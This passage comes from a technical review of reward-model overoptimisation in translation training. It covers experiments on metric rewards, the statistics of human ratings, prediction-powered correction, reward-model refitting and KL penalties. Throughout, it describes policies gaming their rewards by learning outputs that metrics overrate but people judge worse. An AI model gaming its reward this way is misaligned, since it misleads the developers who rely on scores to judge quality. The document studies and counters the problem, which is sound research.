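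In the 2021 experiment, BLEU was misleading in the opposite direction. Shu and colleagues trained four systems that translate into English. For each source sentence, the policy produced ten candidates, and training made the one with the highest BLEURT score more probable relative to the one with the lowest. BLEURT rose for all four language pairs, but BLEU fell for three. The largest drop was for Japanese–English, from 28.8 to 20.8.

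Crowd workers then compared the trained policies with their baselines for three of the language pairs, judging adequacy, fluency and coverage (how much of the source's information the translation keeps). Coverage improved slightly in all three. Adequacy was better in 24% of cases and worse in 22%, and fluency improved as often as it worsened. For Japanese–English, where BLEU fell by 8 points, raters found adequacy worse in 29% of cases and better in 26%, a much smaller decline than the BLEU loss would suggest.

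But this is weak evidence of an improvement. With 150 sentences, the 6-point lead in coverage has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take more than 400 sentences. The workers also judged mainly against the human reference, because few of them could read the source language. BLEURT uses the same reference, so a mistake in the reference could distort both the reward and the ratings.

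Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They considered 25 better than the baseline's, 10 about as good and 5 worse. They found nothing like the hotel review that Yan and colleagues' policy learned to produce with BLEURT as its reward. This may be because their ten candidates came from beam search, which looks for the most probable translations and so seldom includes bizarre ones.

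### Three policies trained on xCOMET

Ramos and colleagues trained NLLB, the translation model that He and colleagues also used, to translate English into German. The simplest version used PPO with one xCOMET score for the whole translation as the reward. Another used PPO with a reward for each token, based on the severity of the errors marked by xCOMET: 8 for a correct token, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. The last version used contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) to learn from pairs of better and worse translations, chosen in advance using xCOMET.

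Token-level rewards doubled the xCOMET gain from sentence-level rewards, but raters didn't prefer the result. One translator scored the two PPO policies almost equally, at 66.9 and 66.8, and the other gave the sentence-level policy 1.5 points more. Both scored CPO below the fine-tuned baseline, by 5.0 and 1.0 points, although CPO had a higher xCOMET score. CPO also scored above the baseline on BLEURT and a newer CometKiwi, but below it on COMET-22, BLEU and chrF.

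CPO's BLEU score lies between those of the original NLLB model and the fine-tuned baseline, so CPO may have started from the original model. If so, its low human score could be partly due to the missing fine-tuning rather than the reward.

In a second test, the raters compared the two PPO methods on longer texts, this time with the language model Tower as the policy. They gave the token-level version an average of 82.6, which was 2.3 points above the other. Its xCOMET score was also higher, by 1.4 points. The reward therefore predicted the raters' order on the longer texts but not on the shorter ones, where the difference between the two policies may have been too small to measure.

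### Large gains from picking the best of 1,024

Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes without any extra training. These are the average ESA scores for English–Japanese:

| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | +16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | +22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | +9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | +5.9 |
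| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | +5.2 |

Every model improved, and the weakest improved most. Tan and colleagues also report that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one, but the scores support this only in part. The 14-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates led the 72-billion model with one by 0.4 points, and the two smallest models never caught up with the 72-billion model. With only 50 segments, a lead that small is weak evidence. The 7-billion model even scored below the 3-billion model when each produced a single translation.

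For these models and this language pair, any overoptimisation had not cancelled the gain by 1,024 candidates. Quality could have peaked at a smaller number, because raters saw only the two extremes, one candidate and 1,024.

The results differed for English–Icelandic, where all the neural metrics rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, but BLEU and chrF++ fell significantly for every model except the largest. The smaller models often mixed Chinese and other unrelated languages into their Icelandic, and neither CometKiwi nor the metrics used for evaluation penalised this enough. No one rated the Icelandic output, so the gain in the neural metrics remains unconfirmed for the language pair where there was most reason to doubt it.

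### TranslateGemma's mixed results

To train TranslateGemma, Google first fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general language model, on human translations and on translations by Gemini, many of which had the highest MetricX score among 128 candidates. It then used reinforcement learning with five rewards: MetricX, a model that marks errors, chrF, a judge of how natural the text sounds, and a general reward model for other abilities.

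The 27-billion-parameter version improved on MetricX for all 55 language pairs in the automatic test. Professional translators then rated ten language pairs using MQM, in which a lower score is better. The average score fell from 6.4 to 5.9. English–Serbian and English–Marathi improved most, by 1.7 and 1.6 points. The two pairs into German were 0.1 worse, which Google treats as equal, and Japanese–English was 1.8 worse. Google traced the Japanese–English decline to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common.

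The rankings of two models of different sizes reveal a wider gap:

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | Average MQM over ten pairs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 12B | 3.60 | 7.9 |
| Original Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 | 6.4 |

The smaller, trained 12-billion-parameter model scored better than the original 27-billion-parameter model on both MetricX and COMET-22. Raters scored the original model better in seven of the ten language pairs, worse in two and equal in one. The automatic and human scores come from different test sets, which may explain part of the reversal. Raters never saw the 12-billion model's own baseline, so the result doesn't show that training harmed it. A developer who replaced the large model with the small one because of its MetricX score would still probably have made the translations worse.

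Neither result isolates the reward. The raters compared the finished models with Gemma 3, so the ratings measure fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together.

### What the confirmed gains have in common

The largest gains in human ratings came from models that started out weak. Tan and colleagues' small models produced many poor Japanese translations, and a metric that could detect poor translations was enough to avoid them. Gains shrank as the models improved, as one would expect if metrics are better at detecting bad translations than at distinguishing between good ones.

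Starting with a weak policy helps only if the reward model can detect that policy's typical faults. It apparently could in Japanese, but in Icelandic it missed Chinese text mixed into the translations. The target language alone doesn't determine whether raters see a gain, since TranslateGemma's raters saw clear gains in Marathi and Swahili.

How a system uses the reward may also matter. Best-of-n sampling can output only translations the original policy already produces, and the two PPO policies learned from scores on their own latest translations. CPO, which produced the one clear reversal, learned from a fixed set of comparisons. But one experiment with 200 sentences isn't enough to show that the method caused the reversal.

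Published human checks probably give too favourable a picture of reward gains. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. Some of those teams may have run a small check, found no gain and left it out. If 40 teams each tested a reward that brought no gain in human ratings, on average one would still find an improvement that passed the usual 95% test, and that team would have the most reason to publish.

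### How rater noise can look like a gap

Let d be the human score of the new policy's translation minus that of the baseline's translation of the same sentence. The human gain is the average of d over L rated sentences, and its standard error is

SE = s_d / √L

where s_d is the standard deviation of d. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

Suppose that s_d is 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With 200 sentences, the standard error is 1.41 and the margin is 2.8 points:

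| True human gain | Chance that 200 sentences confirm it | Sentences needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99% | 32 |
| 5 | 94% | 126 |
| 2 | 29% | 785 |
| 1 | 11% | 3,140 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of sentences needed to detect it. If the xCOMET ratings were about this noisy, the gains of 2 to 3 points in human ratings for the two PPO policies were close to the smallest that 200 sentences can detect.

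If a reward rises but human ratings show no significant gain, there may be too few ratings to detect one. Noise can also reverse a ranking. If policy B is truly 1 point better than policy A, A will still rate higher on a sample of 200 sentences 24% of the time. A developer whose reward model correctly scored B higher would then wrongly conclude that it disagrees with human raters.

Chance can produce the appearance of overoptimisation even more easily. Suppose people rate five equally good checkpoints from one training run while the reward keeps rising. Each checkpoint is equally likely to get the highest average rating, so the ratings peak before the last checkpoint four times out of five. The result looks like a policy that improved and then got worse. The apparent peak after one Grow step in the ReST experiment could have arisen this way.

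Noise in the ratings also makes reward models look inaccurate on single sentences. If raters' errors are independent and equally large, even a reward model that predicts the average rater perfectly correlates with one rater at only √r, where r is the correlation between two raters. For English–Japanese at WMT 2025, r was 0.28, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.53. For two translators in the xCOMET study, r was 0.59, which would raise the maximum to 0.77.

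The opposite mistake is to trust the size of a gain that barely passed the test. In the example above, a measured gain must exceed 2.8 points to count as confirmed. If the true gain is 1 point, any gain that counts as confirmed will be more than 2.8 times the true one.

### Rating designs that reduce the noise

The cheapest improvement is to rate both systems on the same sentences. The variance of d is

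s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r₁₂ · s₁ · s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two systems' scores and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Some sentences are hard for every system, so r₁₂ is usually positive and part of the variation cancels out. If both standard deviations are 20 and r₁₂ is 0.5, s_d is 20. With different sentences for each system it would be 28, and the same precision would take twice as many ratings.

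In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that using different sentences instead of the same ones raised the variance on six WMT datasets by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

It also helps if one person rates both translations, because a strict rater then lowers both scores. For TranslateGemma, Google gave every system's translation of a document to the same rater.

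With a fixed budget, new sentences are usually worth more than second opinions. If k people rate each sentence,

SE² = ( s_sentence² + s_rater² / k ) / L

where s_sentence is the true variation in d between sentences and s_rater is the noise from raters. Take values of 12 and 16, which give the s_d of 20 used above. Four ratings for each of 50 sentences give a standard error of 2.04, while one rating for each of 200 sentences gives 1.41. Both cost 200 ratings per system. The repeated ratings are still useful for measuring how well raters agree.

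In the test by Zouhar and colleagues, contrastive ESA made raters faster and brought their scores closer together. But when raters saw three translations at once, Gemini's lead over the weakest system shrank by 17%, about as much as the disagreement between raters did. The ranking from a random part of the data became only slightly more stable (0.813 against 0.802, where 1 is perfect). The speed gain is the firmer benefit, and it lets raters score more segments in the same time.

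The new protocol also describes what each range of scores means and allows only steps of 5 points. In a smaller test where raters scored one translation at a time, these two changes cut the average difference between raters from 15.9 to 13.4. They did not make the ranking more stable, and raters took about 10% longer.

Pearmut, rating software by Zouhar and Kocmi, makes such a study easier to set up. Five researchers who tried it needed 11 minutes on average to get a working example, compared with 19 to 25 minutes for four other tools. Pearmut can also send more ratings to the systems currently ahead. This is efficient for finding the best system but less suitable for measuring a gap, because a policy with a high reward and poor translations would receive few ratings.

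### Combining a metric with a few human ratings

Small gains are expensive to measure even with a good design. A metric can score thousands of sentences at almost no cost, but its average score may be wrong. Prediction-powered estimation corrects that average using human ratings of a small sample. Gao and colleagues adapted this method to compare translation systems.

In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

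1. Score both systems' translations of many sentences with the metric, and take the average difference.
2. Have people rate both systems' translations of a smaller random sample, and score these with the metric too. For each sentence, subtract the metric difference from the human difference.
3. Add the average from the second step to the average from the first.

As an invented example, suppose that the metric uses the same scale as the human ratings. On 10,000 unrated sentences it shows a gain of 2.0, and the differences vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 6. On another 300 sentences with human ratings, the human difference is on average 1.4 points lower than the metric difference, with a standard deviation of 5. Then

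estimated human gain = 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6

SE = √( 6²/10,000 + 5²/300 ) = 0.295

and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.18. The policy has probably improved, but by much less than the metric indicates. The metric alone would have given an interval from 1.88 to 2.12, which looks precise and is almost certainly wrong.

If the metric is the reward model itself, the correction also measures how much the reward overstates the human gain. Here it does so by 1.4 points, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.97. Scoring more sentences with the metric would barely reduce the standard error, because the 300 ratings account for 96% of its square.

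The full version multiplies every metric difference by a constant λ:

estimate = λ · (average of m on unrated sentences) + average of (h − λ · m) on rated sentences

where m is the metric difference and h the human difference for a sentence. The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ. The most precise choice is

λ = Cov(h, m) / ( (1 + L/U) · Var(m) )

where L and U are the numbers of rated and unrated sentences, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far h and m vary together. This choice also handles different scales. If the metric carries no information about human scores, λ is 0 and only the ratings count.

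When there are many unrated sentences, using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between h and m. A correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half, and a correlation of 0.3 by only 9%. If h has a standard deviation of 7 in the example, the correlation is 0.71, and 300 rated sentences combined with the metric give the same precision as about 560 rated sentences without it.

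Training against a metric can reduce this saving, though the correction would still remove the bias. In the earlier best-of-200 example, where quality and error varied equally, using the reward would save 50% of the ratings needed to compare two ordinary systems. It would save about 37% when comparing the best-of-200 translations with randomly chosen ones, because the best-of-200 translations have such similar rewards.

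Gao and colleagues tested prediction-powered intervals by drawing samples from WMT data that already had complete human ratings. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a language model used as a metric, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

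They also found that the usual formula can give too many false positives when the rated sample is small. They propose a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the sentence differences to see how often chance alone produces a gain that large. This test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and a rare, severe fault breaks that assumption. The sample may also miss such a fault entirely.

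### Why the rated sentences must come from the system under test

The correction works because it measures the metric's error on the translations being compared. Ratings of an older policy measure the error on that policy's translations, where the error may be much smaller.

Suppose that in the example a developer reuses 300 ratings from an early checkpoint, where the metric overstated the human gain by only 0.3 points. The estimate for the current policy becomes 1.7 instead of 0.6, with an interval from 1.12 to 2.28. Collecting 3,000 ratings of the early checkpoint would narrow the interval to 1.49 to 1.91, which would make the wrong estimate look more certain. WMT's archive of past ratings can't supply the correction either, whatever its size, because it contains no translations by the current policy.

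The rated sentences also need to be a random sample of the texts used to measure the metric gain. If raters see only short news sentences while the metric scores whole documents, the correction may not apply to the documents.

It is safer to have the same people rate the baseline again alongside each new policy than to reuse the baseline's old ratings, even though its translations haven't changed. Rater severity can change between campaigns. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated part of a WMT campaign, the new raters marked far fewer errors. If the original raters had judged only a baseline and the new raters only a new policy, the policy would have seemed to remove most of the errors.

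## Does refitting the reward model on recent human ratings close the gap?

A developer can use human ratings of the latest policy's translations to refit the reward model before the next round of training. In simulations with instruction-following models, refitting narrowed the gap but did not close it. "Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" proposed refitting for translation but did not test it, so the experimental evidence comes from other tasks.

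### What the ReST researchers proposed

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest having people rate some of the samples from each Grow step, then fine-tuning the reward model on those ratings before the next Grow step. Ideally, the ratings would arrive before the Improve steps, so that the refitted reward model could rescore the samples and affect which ones the policy imitates. They consider correcting the reward model essential if training needs several Grow steps, because each one adds to the risk of overfitting.

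They took the idea from two projects on dialogue assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's project, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepMind's Sparrow.

Liu and colleagues saw their policies learn to produce bad translations, as did He and colleagues. Both teams tried to repair the reward by adding automatic checks instead of collecting new ratings, so their results don't show whether refitting would have worked.

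### How a refit works

For translation, the procedure could look like this:

1. Pause training and sample translations from the latest policy.
2. Choose which of them people should rate.
3. Have people rate them under the protocol that produced the existing training data, together with some older translations.
4. Set aside a random part of the new ratings as a test set.
5. Train the reward model on the remaining new ratings, mixed with the old ones.
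6. Compare the old and refitted reward models on the test set and on an older one. If the refitted model is more accurate on recent translations and no worse on older ones, resume training with it.

The test set needs to be fairly large. If a reward model picks the better of two translations 70% of the time, its accuracy measured on 200 test pairs has a margin of error of about 6 points.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests one way to decide when to pause training for new ratings. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. A developer could collect new ratings when this gap widens. The warning isn't fully reliable, because the two models can make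 the same errors.

### Why the ratings need to be recent

In the earlier example, a fault that began in 0.1% of translations spread as the policy trained on filtered samples. If p is the faulty share, the chance that 500 random ratings contain no faulty translation is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰:

| Rounds of training before people rate the policy | Faulty share | Expected cases in 500 ratings | Chance of no cases |
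|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 9% | 45 | Practically 0 |

Collecting 45 examples of faulty translations from the original policy would take about 45,000 ratings. After two rounds of training, 500 ratings are enough, because about one translation in eleven is faulty. A developer who waits until examples are plentiful therefore lets faulty translations become more common.

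Rating the highest-scoring translations can reveal the fault earlier. Suppose translations with the fault always score in the top 1%. Even if they are only 0.1% of all output, they make up 10% of that group, so 500 ratings from the group would include about 50 cases. The developer would have to score 50,000 samples with the reward model, which takes little compute, but people would still rate only 500. However, this selection can't find good translations that the reward model underrates, and it doesn't measure the average error across the policy's output, so the test set should stay random.

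Developers can also choose cases on which several reward models disagree. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, do this with a single network that has 100 additional small output networks. For each prompt they sample 16 responses and select the pair for which the 100 predicted preferences vary most. One of the least informative pairs in their examples was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", two versions of the same answer. A rater's choice between nearly identical translations would teach the reward model equally little. But the 100 output networks share most of the reward model's weights, so they may all overrate the same fault and not disagree about it.

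All these methods depend on what the policy produces. If it almost never produces the best translation of a sentence, raters will almost never see that translation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) raises this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on human judgements. In translation, raters could also score some human translations or the output of other systems.

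### Which loss to use

If raters give each translation a score h, the usual loss is the squared error:

L_sq = average of ( r(x, y) − h )²

If they choose between two translations, or if the developer turns scores into comparisons, the loss is

L_pair = average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where y⁺ is the preferred translation. This is the loss that Tan and Monz used for ReMedy, without the margin m.

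Either loss can combine old and new ratings:

L = (1 − w) · L_old + w · L_new

The weight w matters because there are few new ratings. Suppose there are 100,000 old ratings and 500 new ones. If every rating counts equally, the new ones contribute only 0.5% of the loss. Setting w to 0.2 makes each new rating count 50 times as much as an old one. Too high a weight could make the reward model memorise the 500 examples, which would show up on the test set.

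Refitting with squared error can widen the gap when different people supply the new ratings. If they are more lenient than the original raters and score only the newest policy, the reward model learns to overrate that policy's translations. The new batch should therefore include some older translations, whose scores show how much the two groups of raters differ in severity. The pairwise loss largely avoids the problem if the same person judges both translations in a pair.

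Some comparison pairs should contain one translation from the newest policy and one from the baseline. If both translations always come from the newest policy, the comparisons don't show whether that policy is better than the baseline.

### Why scores before and after a refit aren't comparable

With the pairwise loss, only the difference between two rewards for the same source sentence matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward functions

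r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x)

predict exactly the same preferences, because c(x) cancels out. A refit can therefore raise or lower all the scores for a sentence without changing the order of its translations. Squared error ties rewards to the human scale, but the scores still change because the refit corrects some errors and may introduce others.

In this invented example, the translations are the same in both rows:

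| Reward model | Baseline's score | Policy's score | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| After the refit | 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.07 |

A developer who compared 0.80 with 0.62 would conclude that the policy had become worse, although it hasn't changed. To measure a reward gain, the same reward model has to score both the baseline and the policy. Even the fall from 0.10 to 0.07 doesn't prove that the refit removed an overestimate, because the new model may use a narrower scale.

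*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) addresses the difference in scale by adjusting each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This removes a uniform shift or stretch, but not a shift that varies by sentence. The adjustment should use one fixed set of translations, because adjusting each policy's scores separately would make every policy average 0 and erase the gain.

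ReST's thresholds have the same problem. A threshold of 0.9 might keep 5% of samples under the old reward model and 1% under the new one. RAFT, a related method that Gulcehre and colleagues compare with their own, keeps a fixed share of samples, so its rule would still work after a refit, especially if the developer applied it to each source sentence separately.

### What experiments with human raters found

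Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the training data contained too few high-quality answers. They therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added these comparisons to the existing ones and trained new reward models. They then trained new policies against these models and repeated the cycle. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they collected data from several saved versions of the policy at once.

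To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings on datasets of about the same size. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other held about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 from models that used best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset.

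This is the best evidence with human raters that rating newer outputs helps a developer more than rating more of the old ones. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the latest policies, because a third of the mixed dataset came from best-of-n sampling.

Bai and colleagues' study also doesn't show that refitting closed the gap. In the main series of experiments, the refitted reward models helped to produce considerably better policies, but they still didn't accurately predict how strongly crowdworkers would prefer those policies. The researchers attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

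The last reward model, trained on all the data, predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy for answers from early models, 70% for those from best-of-n sampling and 67% for those from the latest policies, where chance would be 50%. Better answers tend to be closer in quality and therefore harder to choose between, so the decline doesn't mean that the refit failed. Choosing between translations would probably also get harder as translation policies improve, even if developers always had fresh ratings.

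Glaese and colleagues ran a similar cycle to train the assistant Sparrow. They added new human judgements to the training data, retrained the reward models and used the improved assistant to collect the next batch. They report that the final version broke their rules in only 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. But they don't report results for a version whose reward models stayed fixed, so it is unknown how much refitting contributed.

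The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeated updates to preference data and reward models as normal in production systems. This shows that developers consider the updates worthwhile, but not how much of the gap the updates close.

### What simulations found

Simulated raters make it practical to run many rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained small language models to follow instructions, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The reward models they refitted had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they sampled two responses from the latest policy for each of 1,000 instructions and labelled the better one. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it with PPO.

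They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Train the reward model on the newest labels only | Much better than after one round |
| Train on an equally large sample from all rounds | Slightly better than using only the newest labels |
| Train on all labels from all rounds | Best results |
| Average the scores of all the rounds' reward models | No significant improvement over using the latest one |
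| Continue training the previous round's policy | Worst results, with no recovery from early overoptimisation |
| Restart each round from the original policy | Most reliable results |

A reward model trained only on the newest labels had 1,000 labelled instructions in every round, the same number as in the first. The policies trained with it still improved substantially, so recent labels helped even without an increase in their number. After one round, the simulated raters' scores fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original exceeded about 200. When every round restarted from the original policy, scores were still positive at that divergence after four rounds. The evidence for using only the newest labels is somewhat weaker because it comes from four repeated runs, compared with eight for other choices.

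When the researchers combined all the labels and restarted the policy each round, the gap between the reward and the simulated raters' scores shrank from round to round. But for most methods, improvements diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method.

The results on restarting suggest a change to ReST, which is to start each Improve step from the original policy instead of the previous one. The previous policy may have already learned a fault, which training with the refitted reward model would then have to undo. In the original policy the fault is still rare, and the refitted reward model has already been trained on examples of it. However, restarting means that each round repeats the earlier training. The simplified ReST by Singh and colleagues already restarts this way, so a developer could combine it with refitting.

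Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied how often to update the reward model and the policy. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. One method collected all its labels from the original policy. Another retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 labels, and two more updated both after every 64. All three methods that updated during training did much better than the first.

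The most efficient method combined frequent updates with the selection of disputed pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched what the method without updates achieved with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction in labels came from choosing more informative pairs rather than from refitting. The researchers also predict a thousandfold reduction at one million labels, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond their data.

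Frequent updates didn't make training stable by themselves. With existing algorithms, performance collapsed after a certain number of updates. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing how the policy learns. For each response, their algorithm uses

p − 1/2 + ε

as the training signal, where p is the predicted probability that raters prefer it to another response and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, a response that raters are expected to like as often as not gives no signal, while the addition makes the policy slightly more likely to produce it again.

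Both simulations probably make refitting look better than it would with human raters. The same simulated raters supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited their errors would have counted as improved. The simulated raters also kept the same standards in every round.

### Why yearly updates to public metrics aren't the same

Developers of metrics such as COMET and MetricX release new versions as WMT publishes more ratings. Tan and Monz followed the usual practice of training their metric on earlier years' data and testing it on the current year. Updating a metric with newer ratings helps it keep up with translation systems in general. Refitting a reward model, by contrast, corrects its errors on one policy during that policy's training.

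WMT's ratings don't cover a policy that nobody has submitted, and even a submitted policy may change many times before the ratings appear. A metric refitted on those ratings might still help indirectly. For example, the 2025 ratings cover Shy-hunyuan-MT, which its developers trained with xCOMET as one of its rewards. A metric trained on those ratings could learn which of the system's translations earlier metrics overrated, though the next policy may exploit other errors.

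In the biomedical study by Zouhar and colleagues, a fairly small number of new ratings improved COMET, so refitting a reward model may not need many. But those ratings corrected COMET on a new subject, and no policy had trained against the metric. It may be harder to correct a metric on translations that a policy has learned to produce because the metric overrates them.

### Why some of the gap can remain

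A refitted reward model has learned from ratings of the policy's earlier translations, and the policy starts to produce different ones as soon as training resumes. In every round, Wolf and colleagues found that the refitted reward model's scores were closest to those of the simulated raters when the policy's responses resembled the labelled ones, and that the difference grew again as the responses became less similar. A developer can shorten the delay between collecting ratings and refitting by refitting more often, but can't remove it.

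Repeated refitting could in principle reach a point where it no longer changes the reward model. Wolf and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it already fits the outputs of the policy trained against it:

φ* = the φ that minimises E[ ℓ(x, y; φ) ], with y drawn from the policy trained against φ*

where φ stands for the reward model's weights and ℓ is its loss. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point only if, among other things, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that PPO generally doesn't meet this condition. Refitting might therefore keep replacing old faults with new ones.

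The time needed to collect ratings also limits how often a developer can refit. At 53.7 seconds per segment, the speed that Zouhar and colleagues measured for contrastive ESA, 500 ratings take about seven and a half hours. Collecting 500 for each of the 55 language pairs in TranslateGemma's automatic test would take about 410 hours per round. Ratings in one language pair may improve the reward model for others, but correcting a fault such as mixing Chinese into Icelandic might require ratings in the affected language.

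Refitting on recent ratings can also make a reward model worse at what it used to do well. If the latest policy almost never leaves out content, few of the rated translations will contain omissions. A reward model trained only on these ratings could stop penalising omissions, and the policy could start making them again. In an extreme example of one-sided data, Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

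Keeping the old ratings in the mixture reduces this risk. Sparrow's developers also added a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset to each comparison, so that the reward model would learn to reject irrelevant answers. In translation, the developer could add a translation of a different sentence to each comparison, which requires no extra human work. That might teach the reward model to reject outputs like the hotel review that BLEURT scored highly regardless of the reference.

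Errors that raters miss are the hardest to correct. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people who compared Sparrow's answers had never done the separate task of checking for broken rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke them. If a translation policy learns to make mistakes that raters overlook, refitting trains the reward model not to penalize those mistakes. The reward then agrees more closely with the ratings, while the translations get worse.

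Giving raters a more specific task can help. Sparrow's raters tried to make it break one particular rule in conversation, then reported whether it had. Translation raters could similarly check only names or only numbers, and names are where TranslateGemma's Japanese–English translations became worse. This works only for faults someone has thought to look for, and each check needs enough data. Sparrow did worse on the rules for which its developers had collected less data.

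## What else keeps reward gains and human ratings together?

Refitting needs new human ratings in every round. Developers can also hold the policy near its starting point, combine several reward models, or build a reward model that makes fewer errors from the start, all of which need few or no new ratings.

### Penalising distance from the starting policy

Training with a KL penalty maximises

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

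where μ is the policy at the start of training and β sets the price of moving away from it. For each source sentence, one policy does best:

π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where exp is the exponential function and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the starting policy with each translation's probability reweighted according to its reward. Two translations with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had at the start, even if one is good and the other is overrated.

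As an invented example, suppose that 89.9% of the starting policy's translations are ordinary, 10% are excellent and 0.1% are faulty. Raters would give them 70, 85 and 10 points. The reward model agrees, except that it gives the faulty ones 100. The formula then gives these policies:

| β | KL divergence | Faulty share | Average reward | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.1% | 71.5 | 71.4 |
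| 20 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.5% | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 12% | 82.8 | 71.8 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 58% | 93.4 | 40.9 |

Of these values of β, 10 gives the best translations, but a developer can't tell this from the rewards, which keep rising as β falls. The penalty also limits real improvement. If the reward model correctly gave the faulty translations 10 points, a β of 3 would produce an average rating of 84.1.

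*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a study of general language models, points out that near the optimum, making bad outputs rarer must lower the penalised reward. In the example with a β of 5, removing every faulty translation would lower the penalised reward by only 0.65 points and raise the average rating from 71.8 to 80.4. But the developer would need a way to recognise faulty translations, such as the length and language rule that He and colleagues used.

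Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested a KL penalty in their simulations of overoptimisation. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. Its effect was much like that of stopping early, although they warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

There is little evidence from translation. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a model to rewrite source sentences so that they are easier to translate, and uses a KL penalty to discourage nonsensical rewrites that score well on a metric. In ReST, raters liked the B-VMPO policy's translations, but its loss combined a penalty with other changes.

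Ramos and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage over REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, to KL control and clipping. Clipping limits each PPO update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. With token-level rewards for English–French, PPO scored 87.17 on COMET-22 and REINFORCE scored 86.24. With xCOMET's sentence score as the reward, REINFORCE was ahead by 0.08 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of KL control from that of clipping.

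### Keeping human translations in the training data

ReST kept human translations in its training mixture, and Yan and colleagues stabilised their runs by mixing in standard imitation learning. Human examples reduce the influence of faults that the reward model fails to penalise.

How much human translations help depends on their share of the training examples. In the earlier filtering example, the faulty share rose from 0.1% to 50% in three rounds. If sound human translations made up half of the training examples, the faulty share would reach about 10% after three rounds and eventually level off at 44%. To stop the fault from spreading, the developer would need at least nine human translations for every sampled one, which would leave the policy little to learn from its own best output.

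The human translations also need to be good. For low-resource languages, He and colleagues continued ordinary training on up to 3 million extra examples collected from the web. Translation quality did not improve consistently, even after they removed examples with length and language faults. Training on the reward with about 10,000 source sentences worked much better. They suspect the web data was poor. If so, adding it to the mixture could introduce new faults.

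### Deciding when to stop

If translation quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can keep a checkpoint from near the peak. The developer can't use the reward to find that checkpoint, because the reward may rise throughout training. Ramos and colleagues stopped training once the rewards had levelled off, but by then a policy that exploits the reward model may be well past its peak quality.

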